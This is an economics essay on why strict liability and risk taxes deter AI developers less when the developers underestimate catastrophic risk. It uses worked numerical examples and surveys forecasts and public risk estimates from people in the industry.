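# Why liability and risk taxes underperform when AI developers underestimate risk

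## What are liability and risk taxes meant to do?

Liability and risk taxes are meant to make those who run a dangerous activity pay for the harm it may do to others. Under liability, they pay after an accident, if the injured sue and a court orders them to pay damages. They pay a risk tax beforehand, whether or not an accident ever happens, and its amount is meant to match the danger. Economists and lawyers developed both ideas for hazards such as factory smoke, blasting and cars.

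Liability and risk taxes are both now part of the debate over AI developers, the companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable AI systems and release them for others to use. American legislators have taken up liability in particular. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes a Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy that would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents. A week later, Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

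### Why a developer left alone takes too much risk

A company that releases a powerful AI system collects the revenue from it, but if the system helps a terrorist build a bioweapon, most of the loss falls on people who never dealt with the company. Economists call this an externality, a cost that one party creates and others bear without compensation. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, treats it as the core policy problem of frontier AI. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, make the same diagnosis, that firms capture the gains from frontier development but do not factor the cost of catastrophic risk into their decisions about what to release and how far to scale.

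The idea goes back to the economist A. C. Pigou, whose key insight, according to Medema (2020), was that the private and social product of an activity can differ. By the time of Coase (1960), the textbook example was a factory whose smoke harms its neighbours. Most economists favoured remedies such as making the owner liable for the damage or taxing the owner according to the amount of smoke.

Without liability or risk taxes, the market would still give developers some reason to be careful. Shavell (2005) explains in *Liability for Accidents* that buyers who can see that a product is dangerous will pay less for it, so its maker has a reason to make it safer. But strangers can't apply this pressure, because they buy nothing from the firm. They could in principle pay the firm to be careful, as a neighbour might pay for a filter on a factory chimney, but the potential victims of an AI catastrophe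 number in the millions and cannot all negotiate with the developer.

Self-preservation may not be enough to restrain a developer, even though its own staff and shareholders would suffer in a large enough disaster. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two players racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AI that can do all the cognitive work humans do). The first to deploy takes nearly the whole prize, and a disaster ruins both, whoever caused it. A player's expected loss from disaster is the same whether it deploys or waits, so that loss doesn't affect its choice, however large it is. The players deploy even when deployment has a negative expected value. In the model, liability stops them once it reaches the combined loss of both players. Self-preservation has no effect only under strong assumptions, above all that holding back leaves the chance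 of disaster unchanged. A developer that thought its own restraint would make the world safer would still have a selfish reason to wait, but it would weigh only its own share of the loss.

### Care and activity

A hypothetical example makes the rules easier to compare. A developer has a system ready for release, and an accident would cause $500 billion in damage to outsiders. Without precautions, the probability of an accident is 1%, and each $1 billion the developer spends on precautions divides that probability by *e* (about 2.72). Deployment is worth $2 billion to the developer before any of these costs, and nobody else gains from it. These figures are illustrative and are not forecasts.

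Expected harm is the probability of an accident multiplied by the damage it would do. Here it starts at 1% of $500 billion, or $5 billion.

The developer decides how much care to take and how much activity to undertake. Care is what it spends on precautions for a given system, such as testing or safeguards against misuse. Activity is whether it builds and deploys systems at all, and how much. In driving, care is keeping to the speed limit, and activity is how many miles you drive. Much of the difference between the legal rules is in how they affect these two decisions.

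Take care first. If the developer spends *x* billion dollars on precautions, expected harm falls to 5*e*^(−*x*) billion, and the total cost to everyone is

*x* + 5*e*^(−*x*).

The first $1 billion spent on care cuts expected harm from $5 billion to about $1.84 billion. Each further dollar removes less harm than the one before. Spending more is worthwhile until one more dollar removes exactly one dollar of expected harm, which happens when 5*e*^(−*x*) = 1, so *x* = ln 5, or about $1.61 billion. At that level, the probability of an accident is 0.2% and expected harm is $1 billion. More care would make the system safer, but it would cost more than the harm it avoided.

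The developer must also decide on activity, meaning whether to deploy the system at all. Even with the best possible care, deployment costs $2.61 billion ($1.61 billion in precautions plus $1 billion in expected harm) and brings in $2 billion, so the developer should not release the system. If the system were worth $4 billion, the developer should release it and spend the same $1.61 billion on precautions.

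With no liability and no tax, the developer gets both decisions wrong. It spends nothing on precautions, because they would protect only other people, and it deploys, because deploying gains it $2 billion. Outsiders bear $5 billion of expected harm.

### Three ways to change the sum

Under strict liability, the developer pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Suppose it is risk-neutral, meaning that it treats a 1% chance of paying $500 billion the same as a certain bill of $5 billion. Its costs are then the cost of care plus expected damages, the same sum that society wants to minimise. It would therefore choose to spend $1.61 billion on care. Its total cost would be $2.61 billion, more than the system is worth, so it would not deploy. If the system were worth $4 billion, it would deploy and expect to make $1.39 billion.

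Weil answers the complaint that strict liability would stifle innovation by arguing that, properly applied, it discourages a project only when the risks exceed the expected benefits. That is true in the last case above, an invented one where the developer receives the entire benefit. But real AI systems may also help people who pay nothing for them, and a developer that paid for all of the harm but collected only part of the benefit would forgo some worthwhile projects. Weil would correct for this by subsidizing the benefits, because excusing developers from responsibility for their risks rewards dangerous projects along with useful ones.

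Under negligence, by contrast, the developer pays damages only if its care fell below a standard set by the court. Suppose the court sets that standard at the best level, $1.61 billion. Spending more would gain the developer nothing, since meeting the standard already frees it from liability. Spending less would expose it to full damages, bringing its expected total cost to at least $2.61 billion, as under strict liability. It therefore spends exactly $1.61 billion, which is the right amount of care. But it then owes nothing if an accident happens, so it leaves the remaining $1 billion of expected harm out of its calculation. It deploys the system for a profit of $0.39 billion, even though society as a whole loses $0.61 billion.

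Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, traces this flaw to the fact that courts generally define negligence by care alone. To set a standard for activity, they would have to establish how much the activity was worth to the injurer and how often the injurer engaged in it, which is hard. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the example of a driver who runs someone over with an SUV. The court will ask whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to other road users. Whether the activity is worth its risk may be the important question for AI, because if a system is still dangerous with the best available precautions, the responsible choice may be to withhold it until better ones exist.

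AI developers in the United States nonetheless mostly face a negligence rule. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) notes that everyone there has a general duty to take reasonable care, and that courts reserve strict liability for cases such as "abnormally dangerous" activities, like storing explosives or keeping wild animals. Frontier AI might qualify, but courts are reluctant to add to that category. Some newer proposals also resemble negligence. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) described senators debating whether the commerce secretary should be able to demand proof that developers are meeting a "duty of care" by taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

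A risk tax, or Pigouvian tax, is a charge on risky activity meant to equal the expected harm to others. In the example, the authorities would charge the developer 5*e*^(−*x*) billion dollars, so the tax would fall as its precautions improved. The developer would again face the full social cost and prefer to spend $1.61 billion on care. With a $1 billion tax on top of that, it would again choose not to deploy. The tax needs to depend on care, because a flat tax of $1 billion, the correct amount for a careful developer, would lead this one to pay, skip the precautions and deploy.

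| Rule | Care if the developer deploys | Developer's own expected cost | Does it deploy for $2 billion? | Net gain or loss to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 | Yes | −$3 billion |
| Negligence | $1.61 billion | $1.61 billion | Yes | −$0.61 billion |
| Strict liability | $1.61 billion | $2.61 billion | No | $0 |
| Risk tax that falls with care | $1.61 billion | $2.61 billion | No | $0 |

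More generally, let *p*(*x*) be the probability of an accident at care *x*, and let *h* be the harm. Both liability rules lead injurers to the care *x*\* that minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, a result Shavell credits to Brown (1973). Under strict liability, an injurer increases its activity until the benefit of doing a little more equals *x*\* + *p*(*x*\*)*h*, whereas under negligence it continues until that benefit falls to *x*\*. The excess activity under negligence grows with the expected harm that remains after due care, so it matters little for mowing lawns but a good deal for blasting. The analysis assumes that victims cannot protect themselves, which seems reasonable for bystanders to an AI disaster, and that courts can collect the damages.

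### When the damages exceed the firm

That second assumption may not hold when the harm is catastrophic. A firm is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the damages it owes, and the damages it cannot pay do not deter it. Weil observes that once damages have bankrupted a company, any further harm is irrelevant to its financial interests. After a large enough disaster, there may also be no working court in which to sue.

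If the developer in the example has $50 billion of assets, that is the most it can lose, so a 1% chance of an accident costs it $0.5 billion in expectation, while the expected loss to outsiders is $5 billion. The first dollar of care would save it only about 50 cents, so under strict liability it takes no care and deploys. A developer with $200 billion spends $0.69 billion on care, which brings its total expected cost to $1.69 billion, and also deploys, leaving $2.5 billion of expected harm. Under a negligence rule, this larger developer takes full care, because meeting the court's standard costs $1.61 billion and frees it from liability, while falling short would cost $1.69 billion. However, it still deploys when it should not. The developer with $50 billion ignores even the negligence standard, because doing so costs it only $0.5 billion in expectation.

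The usual remedies include compulsory insurance and direct regulation. Criminal penalties like those in the Hawley–Murphy bill are another, since the fear of prison does not depend on how much money a company has. A risk tax has the advantage that a firm may be able to afford it even when it could not pay for the damage itself. Shavell gives the example of a firm that has $100,000 and runs a 1% risk of doing $1 million of damage. The expected harm is $10,000, and the firm could easily pay a tax of that amount. Likewise, the $50 billion developer could afford the $1 billion tax on a well-guarded system or the $5 billion tax on an unguarded one, so it would face the right incentives.

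### Who has to know the probability

To set that tax, however, the state must estimate the expected harm before any accident happens. Weil argues that this is manageable for carbon dioxide because each ton's contribution to climate risk is relatively transparent. The risk added by a particular decision at an AI company is far less transparent. Faivre and Cen likewise describe the probability and expected harm of an AI catastrophe as inherently speculative. Under strict liability, a court doesn't need to know the probability because it measures the damage after an accident. This is one reason economists have often preferred liability where harm is easy to trace.

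Under strict liability, however, the developer still has to estimate the probability of an accident before release. In the example, the developer stayed out because it believed that the chance of an accident was 1% without precautions and 0.2% with the best precautions. If it had believed the risk was lower, it would have multiplied a smaller probability by the same $500 billion and expected to owe less. The standard result, that strict liability yields the best care and the best level of activity, assumes that the developer's estimate is right.

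## What does full liability leave uncorrected when a developer underestimates the risk?

Part of liability's appeal comes from a comparison with everyday choices. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil compares the developer's problem with deciding whether to drive, walk or cycle to work. We generally trust people to make such decisions because they bear the downsides and enjoy the benefits themselves. In principle, anyone who has to pay for the harm they cause should also take enough precaution.

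But people also misjudge risks that are entirely their own. Drivers who feel sure they will never crash will drive too fast, even though they would be among the first to get hurt. An AI developer under strict liability can make the same mistake.

### The residual wedge

As before, *p*(*x*) is the true probability of an accident at care *x*, and *h* is the harm. Shavell's proof that strict liability works depends on the injurer minimising the same sum as society, *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*.

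That step fails if the developer has the wrong probability in mind. The belief ratio, θ, is the developer's estimate of the accident probability divided by the true probability. A developer with θ = 0.5 thinks an accident half as likely as it really is. It therefore minimises

*x* + θ*p*(*x*)*h*.

Subtracting this from the true social cost leaves

(1 − θ)*p*(*x*)*h*.

The residual wedge is the expected harm that a fully liable developer still leaves out of its decision. Without liability, a selfish developer would leave out all of the expected harm, *p*(*x*)*h*. Full liability makes it count only the fraction θ of that harm. Better enforcement would not remove the wedge, because the derivation assumes that courts never make mistakes and that the developer can pay all the damages it owes.

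The developer takes too little care because it stops adding precautions when spending one more dollar on them would reduce the damages it expects to pay by one dollar. At that point, the extra dollar would actually prevent 1/θ dollars of harm. With θ = 0.5, the developer turns down precautions that would prevent almost $2 of harm for each dollar spent.

In the running example, true expected harm is 5*e*^(−*x*) billion dollars and the system is worth $2 billion. The developer chooses *x* so that 5θ*e*^(−*x*) = 1, which gives *x* = ln(5θ). If 5θ is 1 or less, the developer expects even the first dollar of care to prevent no more than a dollar of harm, so it spends nothing.

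At θ = 0.5, the developer spends ln 2.5, or $0.92 billion, on care and believes that $1 billion of expected damages remains. The total of $1.92 billion is less than the $2 billion benefit of deploying, so it deploys and expects to gain $0.08 billion. But the true expected harm is $2 billion, so deployment produces an expected net loss of $0.92 billion. The difference between the developer's estimate and the true expected result is exactly $1 billion, which is the residual wedge.

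At θ = 0.1, the developer expects the first dollar it spends on care to save only 50 cents, so it spends nothing. It expects to pay $0.5 billion in damages, and deploys. The net loss is $3 billion, the same as with no liability, even though the developer would owe the full damage.

| Belief ratio θ | Care if it deploys | Total cost it expects | True expected harm if it deploys | Residual wedge | Does it deploy for $2 billion? | Net gain or loss to everyone |
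|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.61 billion | $2.61 billion | $1 billion | $0 | No | $0 |
| 0.8 | $1.39 billion | $2.39 billion | $1.25 billion | $0.25 billion | No | $0 |
| 0.5 | $0.92 billion | $1.92 billion | $2 billion | $1 billion | Yes | −$0.92 billion |
| 0.2 | $0 | $1 billion | $5 billion | $4 billion | Yes | −$3 billion |
| 0.1 | $0 | $0.5 billion | $5 billion | $4.5 billion | Yes | −$3 billion |

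A mild underestimate does no damage here. With θ = 0.8, the developer would take too little care if it deployed, but it still correctly decides not to. It deploys once θ falls below about 0.54, where its expected cost drops to $2 billion.

The pattern is similar for a system worth $4 billion, which society would want the developer to release. A developer that estimates the risk accurately produces a net gain of $1.39 billion. With θ = 0.8, taking too little care loses only about $27 million of that gain, because near the best level of care, the last few precautions prevent barely more expected harm than they cost. With θ = 0.5, the loss is $307 million. With θ = 0.1, the developer takes no care, and the project produces a net loss of $1 billion.

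Underestimation also worsens the judgment-proof problem. A developer with $200 billion can lose at most 40% of the $500 billion in damage. If it judges the risk correctly, it still spends $0.69 billion on care. If it instead believes the accident is half as likely as it really is, it counts only half of that 40%, or a fifth of the true expected harm, and spends nothing on care.

### The same gap in a model of AI release

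*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) reaches the same result in a more elaborate model. One developer can sell a system to some or all of *N* households over two periods. Each user of the system imposes a cost on every household, and the developer may be harmed too. After the harm occurs, the regulator charges the developer the full cost to households. The economists call this an ex-post tax, but it affects the developer's decisions in the same way strict liability would.

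If the developer and society agree about the risk, this charge makes all the developer's decisions socially optimal. If the developer is more optimistic, its expected payoff exceeds the expected benefit to society by

(*N* + χ)(*E*ₛ − *E*_d)μ.

Here μ is the number of users, *E*ₛ is the harm that society expects each user to do to each person exposed, and *E*_d is the harm that the developer expects. The term χ is 1 if the developer also suffers the harm and 0 if it does not. When *E*_d is θ times *E*ₛ, the expression becomes (1 − θ) times the total harm that society expects, which is the residual wedge again. If the developer expects no harm, it wants to release whatever the charge.

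The χ in the formula matters because the developer underestimates the danger to itself as well as to others. Self-preservation therefore can't make up for its underestimate of the danger to others. The model measures welfare by society's beliefs, so it assumes that society's estimate of the risk is more accurate than the developer's.

In the model, households that fear harm to themselves will pay less for the system, so the developer's own view of the danger to customers doesn't matter. But outsiders' fears don't affect the price, so whether the developer takes the danger to them seriously depends entirely on its own estimate.

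Optimism also changes how the developer tests. In the model, it can release the system to a small group first and use the results to decide whether to release it to everyone else. Suppose each user gains $10 from the system, while society expects each user to cause $16 of harm in total. Society would want a small trial, with a wide release only if the results brought the estimate below $10. A developer that expects only $8 of harm per user, and expects to pay for it, releases to everyone at once. It may learn just as much, but it exposes the whole population to the risk.

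Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing as an example of a developer testing before wider deployment. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of its Claude Mythos model to learn about the risks. But in their theoretical model, a developer runs a trial only if it already believes the danger is substantial. Developers that underestimate the risk are therefore the least likely to run one, even though they most need the information.

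### Errors about precautions and errors about danger

A single belief ratio scales down the whole risk by the same proportion, but a developer may be right about one part of the problem and wrong about another. How much care it takes depends on how much it thinks each further dollar of precaution reduces the risk, while its level of activity depends on how much risk it thinks will remain.

Franzoni (2024), in *Efficient liability law when parties genuinely disagree*, calls an injurer "risk-optimistic" if it thinks harm less likely than the victim does at every level of care, and "precaution-optimistic" if it thinks extra care always reduces the probability of harm by more than the victim thinks. In Franzoni's model, neither party need be biased, because the evidence is too thin to settle their disagreement. Under strict liability, however, only the injurer's beliefs determine how much care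 it takes, so the victim's estimate has no effect on care even when it is more accurate.

Suppose a developer knows exactly how well its precautions work but overlooks a background danger that they don't reduce, so it underestimates the probability of an accident by 0.15 percentage points at every level of care. It spends the correct $1.61 billion on precautions, since each dollar removes as much risk as it thinks. But it thinks the remaining chance of an accident is 0.05% instead of 0.2%, so it expects $0.25 billion in damages instead of $1 billion. It therefore deploys the $2 billion system at an expected net loss of $0.61 billion, a mistake that an audit of its safety spending alone would miss.

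A second developer correctly believes that the unprotected system has a 1% chance of disaster, but it overestimates its safeguards. It thinks each $1 billion spent on them divides the risk by 7.4, when the true figure is 2.7. It stops after spending $1.15 billion because it believes it has already removed most of the danger, and it deploys the system expecting $0.5 billion in damages. The true expected harm is $1.58 billion, and the net loss is $0.73 billion. This developer could warn about the dangers of AI as seriously as anyone and still release a system that it should have withheld.

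Underestimating how well precautions work has a different effect. A developer that thought each $1 billion of precautions cut the risk by only 18% would buy none. It would then expect $5 billion in damages and would not release even the $4 billion system. So the same developer may take too little care and also engage in too little activity, and neither mistake would be apparent from its opinion about the overall danger.

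### The chance of having to pay

A developer must also guess what will happen in court. Let λ be the chance, in its opinion, that an accident will lead to full payment of damages. It then minimises

*x* + θλ*p*(*x*)*h*.

If θ and λ are both 0.5, the developer counts only a quarter of the true expected harm. In the example, it spends $0.22 billion on care and deploys, at a net loss of $2.22 billion.

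Under ideal strict liability, λ should be 1. In practice, victims may be unable to show which system hurt them, or a settlement may cover only part of the damage. Suppose a developer expects to escape liability half the time. If it is right, the problem is in the law, and better forecasting would not help. If the courts would actually make it pay every time, the developer is mistaken, but deterrence is weakened just as much.

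Under the American negligence rule, estimates of a developer's liability can differ. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil says the need to prove a lack of reasonable care is a significant barrier to making developers bear the risk. Van der Merwe and colleagues, writing for the legal site Lawfare, stress that frontier developers already have considerable exposure to liability. Both can be right, and a developer that wants reassurance can focus on the difficulty of proof.

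Fear of lawsuits can't fully make up for a low θ either, because λ can't exceed 1. A developer that underestimates the accident probability would count the full true expected harm only if it expected to pay damages larger than the harm.

Liability might even make θ worse. Ramakrishnan, in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, argues that the prospect of tort liability can discourage frontier developers from investigating and disclosing new and poorly understood risks. This matters because society relies heavily on developers to find those risks. The argument would be weaker under ideal strict liability, because a developer would owe the same amount whether or not it knew of the danger, and knowing could help it avoid the accident. But where a court will consider what the company knew, an internal memo about a possible disaster can become evidence against it.

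### When small probabilities count as zero

So far, the developer has underestimated the probability of disaster but has not treated it as zero. *Probability Errors* (2003), by the law professor Eric Posner, examines a cruder mistake, in which people treat any probability below some threshold as zero. Some people who make this mistake take too much care rather than too little.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that an injurer who spends *x* on care has an accident with probability *x*^(−2), and that an accident does harm of 1,000. The total cost is

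*x* + 1,000*x*^(−2).

The total cost is lowest, at 18.9, when *x* is the cube root of 2,000, or about 12.6. The probability of an accident is then 0.63%, and expected harm is 6.3.

Now suppose that the injurer ignores probabilities below a threshold *t*. Spending *t*^(−1/2) on care lowers the probability of harm to the threshold, and spending slightly more seems to the injurer to eliminate all the remaining risk. The alternative is to spend the ordinary 12.6 on care and accept some risk, for a total expected cost of 18.9. The injurer picks whichever option it believes costs less.

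The injurer ignores the risk once care brings it below a threshold. If that threshold is below about 0.28%, reaching it would require spending more than 18.9 on care, which isn't worthwhile for the injurer, who takes the optimal care instead. Between 0.28% and 0.63%, reaching the threshold is worthwhile but requires more than the optimal 12.6, so the injurer takes too much care. Above 0.63%, the injurer reaches the threshold before taking the optimal care and stops too soon. The examples below use one threshold from each range.

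| Threshold | Care | Cost the injurer expects | True expected harm | True total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 12.6 | 18.9 | 6.3 | 18.9 |
| 0.4% | 15.8 | 15.8 | 4.0 | 19.8 |
| 1% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |

With a threshold of 0.4%, the injurer spends an extra 3.2 on care to remove only 2.3 of expected harm. Yet it still engages in too much activity. It thinks the activity costs 15.8, because it counts the cost of care but sees no remaining danger, while the true cost is 19.8. It will therefore go ahead with an activity worth 17, at a net loss of 2.8. The injurer with a threshold of 1% makes the same mistake on a larger scale, since it thinks the activity costs 10 when the true cost is 20. Only the injurer with the lowest threshold sees the full cost and chooses the right levels of both care and activity.

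The belief ratio θ is 1 when the probability is above the threshold and 0 when it is below. Below the threshold, the developer treats the probability as zero, so the residual wedge equals all of the remaining expected harm.

In the AI example, the boundaries between the regions fall at about 0.07% and 0.2%. A developer that ignored probabilities below 0.15% would spend $1.90 billion on care, more than the ideal $1.61 billion, and then deploy the $2 billion system believing that nothing could go wrong. The net loss would be $0.65 billion. High spending on safety therefore does not prove that a developer has estimated the risk correctly, or that it should deploy at all. A developer with a threshold above 1% would see no danger even in the unprotected system and would spend nothing on care.

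A company could behave like this without any psychological quirk. It might set a maximum acceptable risk, approve a system for release once its estimated risk falls below that limit, and then ignore the remaining risk.

### Why experience corrects some mistakes and not others

A developer that underestimates a common harm should soon discover its mistake. Suppose a release will cause about 1,000 accidents, each doing $5 million of damage, so expected harm is again $5 billion. A developer with θ = 0.1 expects about 100 accidents. Once it has paid for several hundred, it will have trouble defending that estimate.

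A single $500 billion disaster with a 1% probability has the same expected harm, $5 billion, but the developer learns almost nothing about the risk in advance. A developer with θ = 0.1 puts the probability at 0.1%. When it releases the system, there is a 99% chance that nothing happens. The developer's estimate put that chance at 99.9%, so the absence of a disaster is slight evidence for the wrong estimate over the true one.

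Suppose the industry makes 50 such releases, each with an independent 1% risk of disaster. There is a 60% chance that no disaster happens. In that case, an impartial observer who initially considered the two estimates equally likely would rationally give the correct one only a 39% chance. The chance of at least one disaster reaches 50% only after 69 releases. To show with 95% confidence that the risk is below 0.1%, a developer would need about 3,000 releases without a disaster.

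Other technologies have the same problem. Franzoni cites a 2016 RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, which estimated that self-driving cars would have to cover billions of miles to demonstrate full reliability, and that this could have taken hundreds of years at the pace of the time. Franzoni also mentions nuclear power, a much older technology over which disagreement persists because accidents are so rare.

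Trout (2025), who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that competing firms are less able to remain overconfident when accidents are both frequent and severe. If AI disasters were frequent and engineers could not quickly prevent them, Trout expects that activity would probably collapse and investment would slow greatly.

When disasters are rare, competition may reward a developer that underestimates the risk for a long time. For the $4 billion system, a developer with θ = 0.1 saves $1.61 billion on precautions that an accurate rival would buy. In 99 releases out of 100 it keeps the savings, which it can use to hire the rival's engineers or cut its prices. Investors who judged the two companies by their results would usually prefer the less careful one.

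Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an interviewer in 2025 that AI's risks are real but that the only way to address them properly is to "ship product and learn", as Guerreiro and colleagues report. That approach is reasonable for harms that appear early and in small amounts, when the developer can still withdraw the system. It is much less reassuring for a catastrophe, because the developer may learn nothing clear until the disaster happens. Near misses could help if they had the same causes as the disaster, but a long record of chatbots giving bad tax advice would be of little use in estimating the chance that one will help somebody make a pathogen.

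Parisi and Luppi (2009), in *Beyond Liability*, describe an optimism bias that leads people to think risks are less likely to materialise for themselves than for others. People with this bias take excessive risks despite the threat of liability, even when they have accurate statistics. A developer with this bias could accept that a typical company's release has a 1% chance of ending in disaster and still put its own at 0.1%.

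## Do AI developers underestimate the risk?

Nobody can calculate a real developer's belief ratio, because nobody knows the true probability of an AI catastrophe. The evidence is therefore indirect. Researchers can compare developers' forecasts of more ordinary events with what happened, compare developers' views on catastrophe with outsiders' views, or look for features of the industry that would bias developers' estimates in one direction.

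Comparing developers' risk estimates with those of outsiders gives only limited evidence of whether developers underestimate the risk, because outsiders disagree enormously. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an exercise with 22 people who held opposing views of the danger. The worried experts put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical forecasters put it at 0.12%. A developer that put the chance at 5% would have a belief ratio of 0.25 if the worried experts were right and about 42 if the sceptics were. Liability would deter it far too little in the first case and far too much in the second.

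### Forecasts that have come due

Forecasts of AI progress are easier to score, and they matter for risk because a developer that expects slow progress may not have its safeguards ready in time. Sellers (2026) reports in *AI could make humans extinct say researchers* that Anthropic and OpenAI both say recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors, is happening faster than they expected. Many researchers consider this process the most likely route to losing control of AI.

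Elon Musk, who leads xAI, erred in the other direction. He wrote in December 2024 that AI would probably surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025, which was too early.

Outsiders have also underestimated how fast AI would advance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a panel that began in 2025 with more than 300 experts and 60 superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, by 2040. In September 2026, Live Science reported that OpenAI had published an AI solution to one of them, on the equations of fluid flow, that month. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, a machine-written summary, reports that superforecasters in an older tournament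 gave an average probability of 9.7% to AI advances that later happened, while specialists gave 24.6%.

People who worry about AI do not seem worse at this kind of forecasting. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored forecasts by a group of mostly junior AI professionals, three-quarters of whom gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction. Their median forecasts for tests of AI research ability in 2025 were mostly right.

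Test scores give only indirect evidence about whether developers underestimate the risk of accidents. A direct check would compare the rates of misuse and malfunction a developer predicted before each release with the rates it saw afterwards. Even a developer that predicted those rates accurately might misjudge the risk of a disaster with different causes.

### Young firms and rare disasters

Trout gives reasons to expect developers to underestimate the risk. No firm has more than a few years' experience with the technology, and there has been no major accident to learn from. Founders of technology startups tend to be optimistic and overconfident, and venture capitalists reward this because one enormous success can pay for many failures. Young firms also rely more on intuition than on established methods of risk management, and intuition is unreliable for rare disasters.

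Trout's employer sells AI insurance and could gain from the article's main recommendation, which is to require such insurance for catastrophic risks. Trout states that the company did not fund the research, but the argument is still worth checking against the studies it relies on.

Trout cites two reviews for the claim about founders, one from 2014 by Thomas Åstebro and colleagues and one from 2018 by Sari Pekkala Kerr, William Kerr and Tina Xu. Both cover entrepreneurs in general and predate the present AI industry. Åstebro and colleagues treat overconfidence and a taste for risk as separate reasons why people start companies, and a founder who enjoys risk may still estimate it correctly. A founder who is too confident of finding customers also doesn't necessarily underestimate the risk that a model will help somebody make a pathogen.

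Trout relies mainly on insurance research for evidence that people neglect rare disasters. Paul Slovic and colleagues found in 1977 that people preferred to insure against small, likely losses, and Howard Kunreuther and Mark Pauly asked in 2004 why people fail to insure against large ones. But a household may go without flood cover because it thinks the premium is too high or expects the government to help, not only because it underestimates the risk. Trout acknowledges that most of these studies concern consumers or do not separate them from firms, and cites a 2018 book by Kunreuther and Michael Useem as evidence that managers have the same biases. Trout says that older firms do better in industries that have already had a catastrophe.

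Psychological biases can also lead developers to overestimate the risk. Trout notes that people sometimes greatly exaggerate very small probabilities instead of ignoring them, and that they overestimate the likelihood of events that come vividly to mind. Extinction comes to mind easily in a company whose staff routinely debate it.

Trout also cites the sociologist John Downer's point that managers keep their posts for only a few years and investors watch quarterly earnings, so hardly anyone gains from preventing a very rare accident. That seems right, but it would be true even of a manager who knew the odds exactly, so it helps explain why developers might take too little care but not why their belief ratio would be low.

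Trout's argument makes it plausible that a typical startup underestimates risk, but it includes no measurements from AI companies. It also fits Google DeepMind less well than it fits some other developers, because Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which is decades old.

### How the most optimistic developer gets selected

A low belief ratio can arise even if nobody is biased. Suppose five developers could each build the same system, and each makes an honest estimate of the accident probability:

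estimate = true probability × *e*^ε.

The error ε is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each developer is as likely to guess too high as too low, and about two-thirds of the estimates fall within a factor of 2.7 of the truth.

The lowest of five such errors averages −1.163, and *e*^(−1.163) is 0.31, so the most optimistic developer's estimate is typically about 31% of the true value. The figure would be 57% with two developers and 21% with ten.

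If developers otherwise have the same costs and benefits, the one with the lowest risk estimate is the most likely to release its system. In the running example, a developer with θ = 0.31 spends $0.45 billion on care and releases the $2 billion system at an expected net loss of $1.65 billion. Each of the five developers has a 27% chance of guessing low enough to release it (θ below about 0.54), but the chance that at least one does is 79%. Trout calls this a version of the winner's curse, in which a bidder wins an auction by overestimating the item's value.

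The calculation assumes that the five errors are independent, which real developers' errors are not. Their researchers read the same papers, run similar tests and move between companies. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the average lowest error shrinks to

−1.163√(1 − ρ).

At a correlation of 0.5, the lowest estimate is typically 44% of the true value. At 0.8, it is typically 59%, and the chance that at least one developer releases the system falls to about 46%.

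However, when errors are correlated, the developers can all be wrong together, so their agreement is poor evidence that they are right. At ρ = 0.8, the shared part of the error has a standard deviation of 0.89. If it is one standard deviation too low, all five estimates shrink by a further factor of 2.4, and the lowest is typically about 24% of the true risk. If it is one standard deviation too high, even the most optimistic developer will usually overestimate the risk.

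Selection also matters less if the most optimistic developer lacks the skill to build the system first, or if the prize is so large that all five would go ahead anyway. A developer could correct for the effect by treating its rivals' hesitation as a sign that its own estimate is too low. A similar process may shape a company's staff, since people who find the danger intolerable can leave, although some people join AI companies because they are worried about the danger.

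### Developers who sound more worried than outsiders

Taken alone, public statements by prominent people at AI companies might suggest that developers overestimate the risk. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed. Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* quotes Hubinger's personal estimate that the chance of AI killing all humans is ">10% within the next decade", and his admission that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

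Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25% chance in 2025 that things go "really, really badly", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board, sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon, according to Chivers' *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). Some in the industry are sceptical, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists an estimate of under 0.01% from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist.

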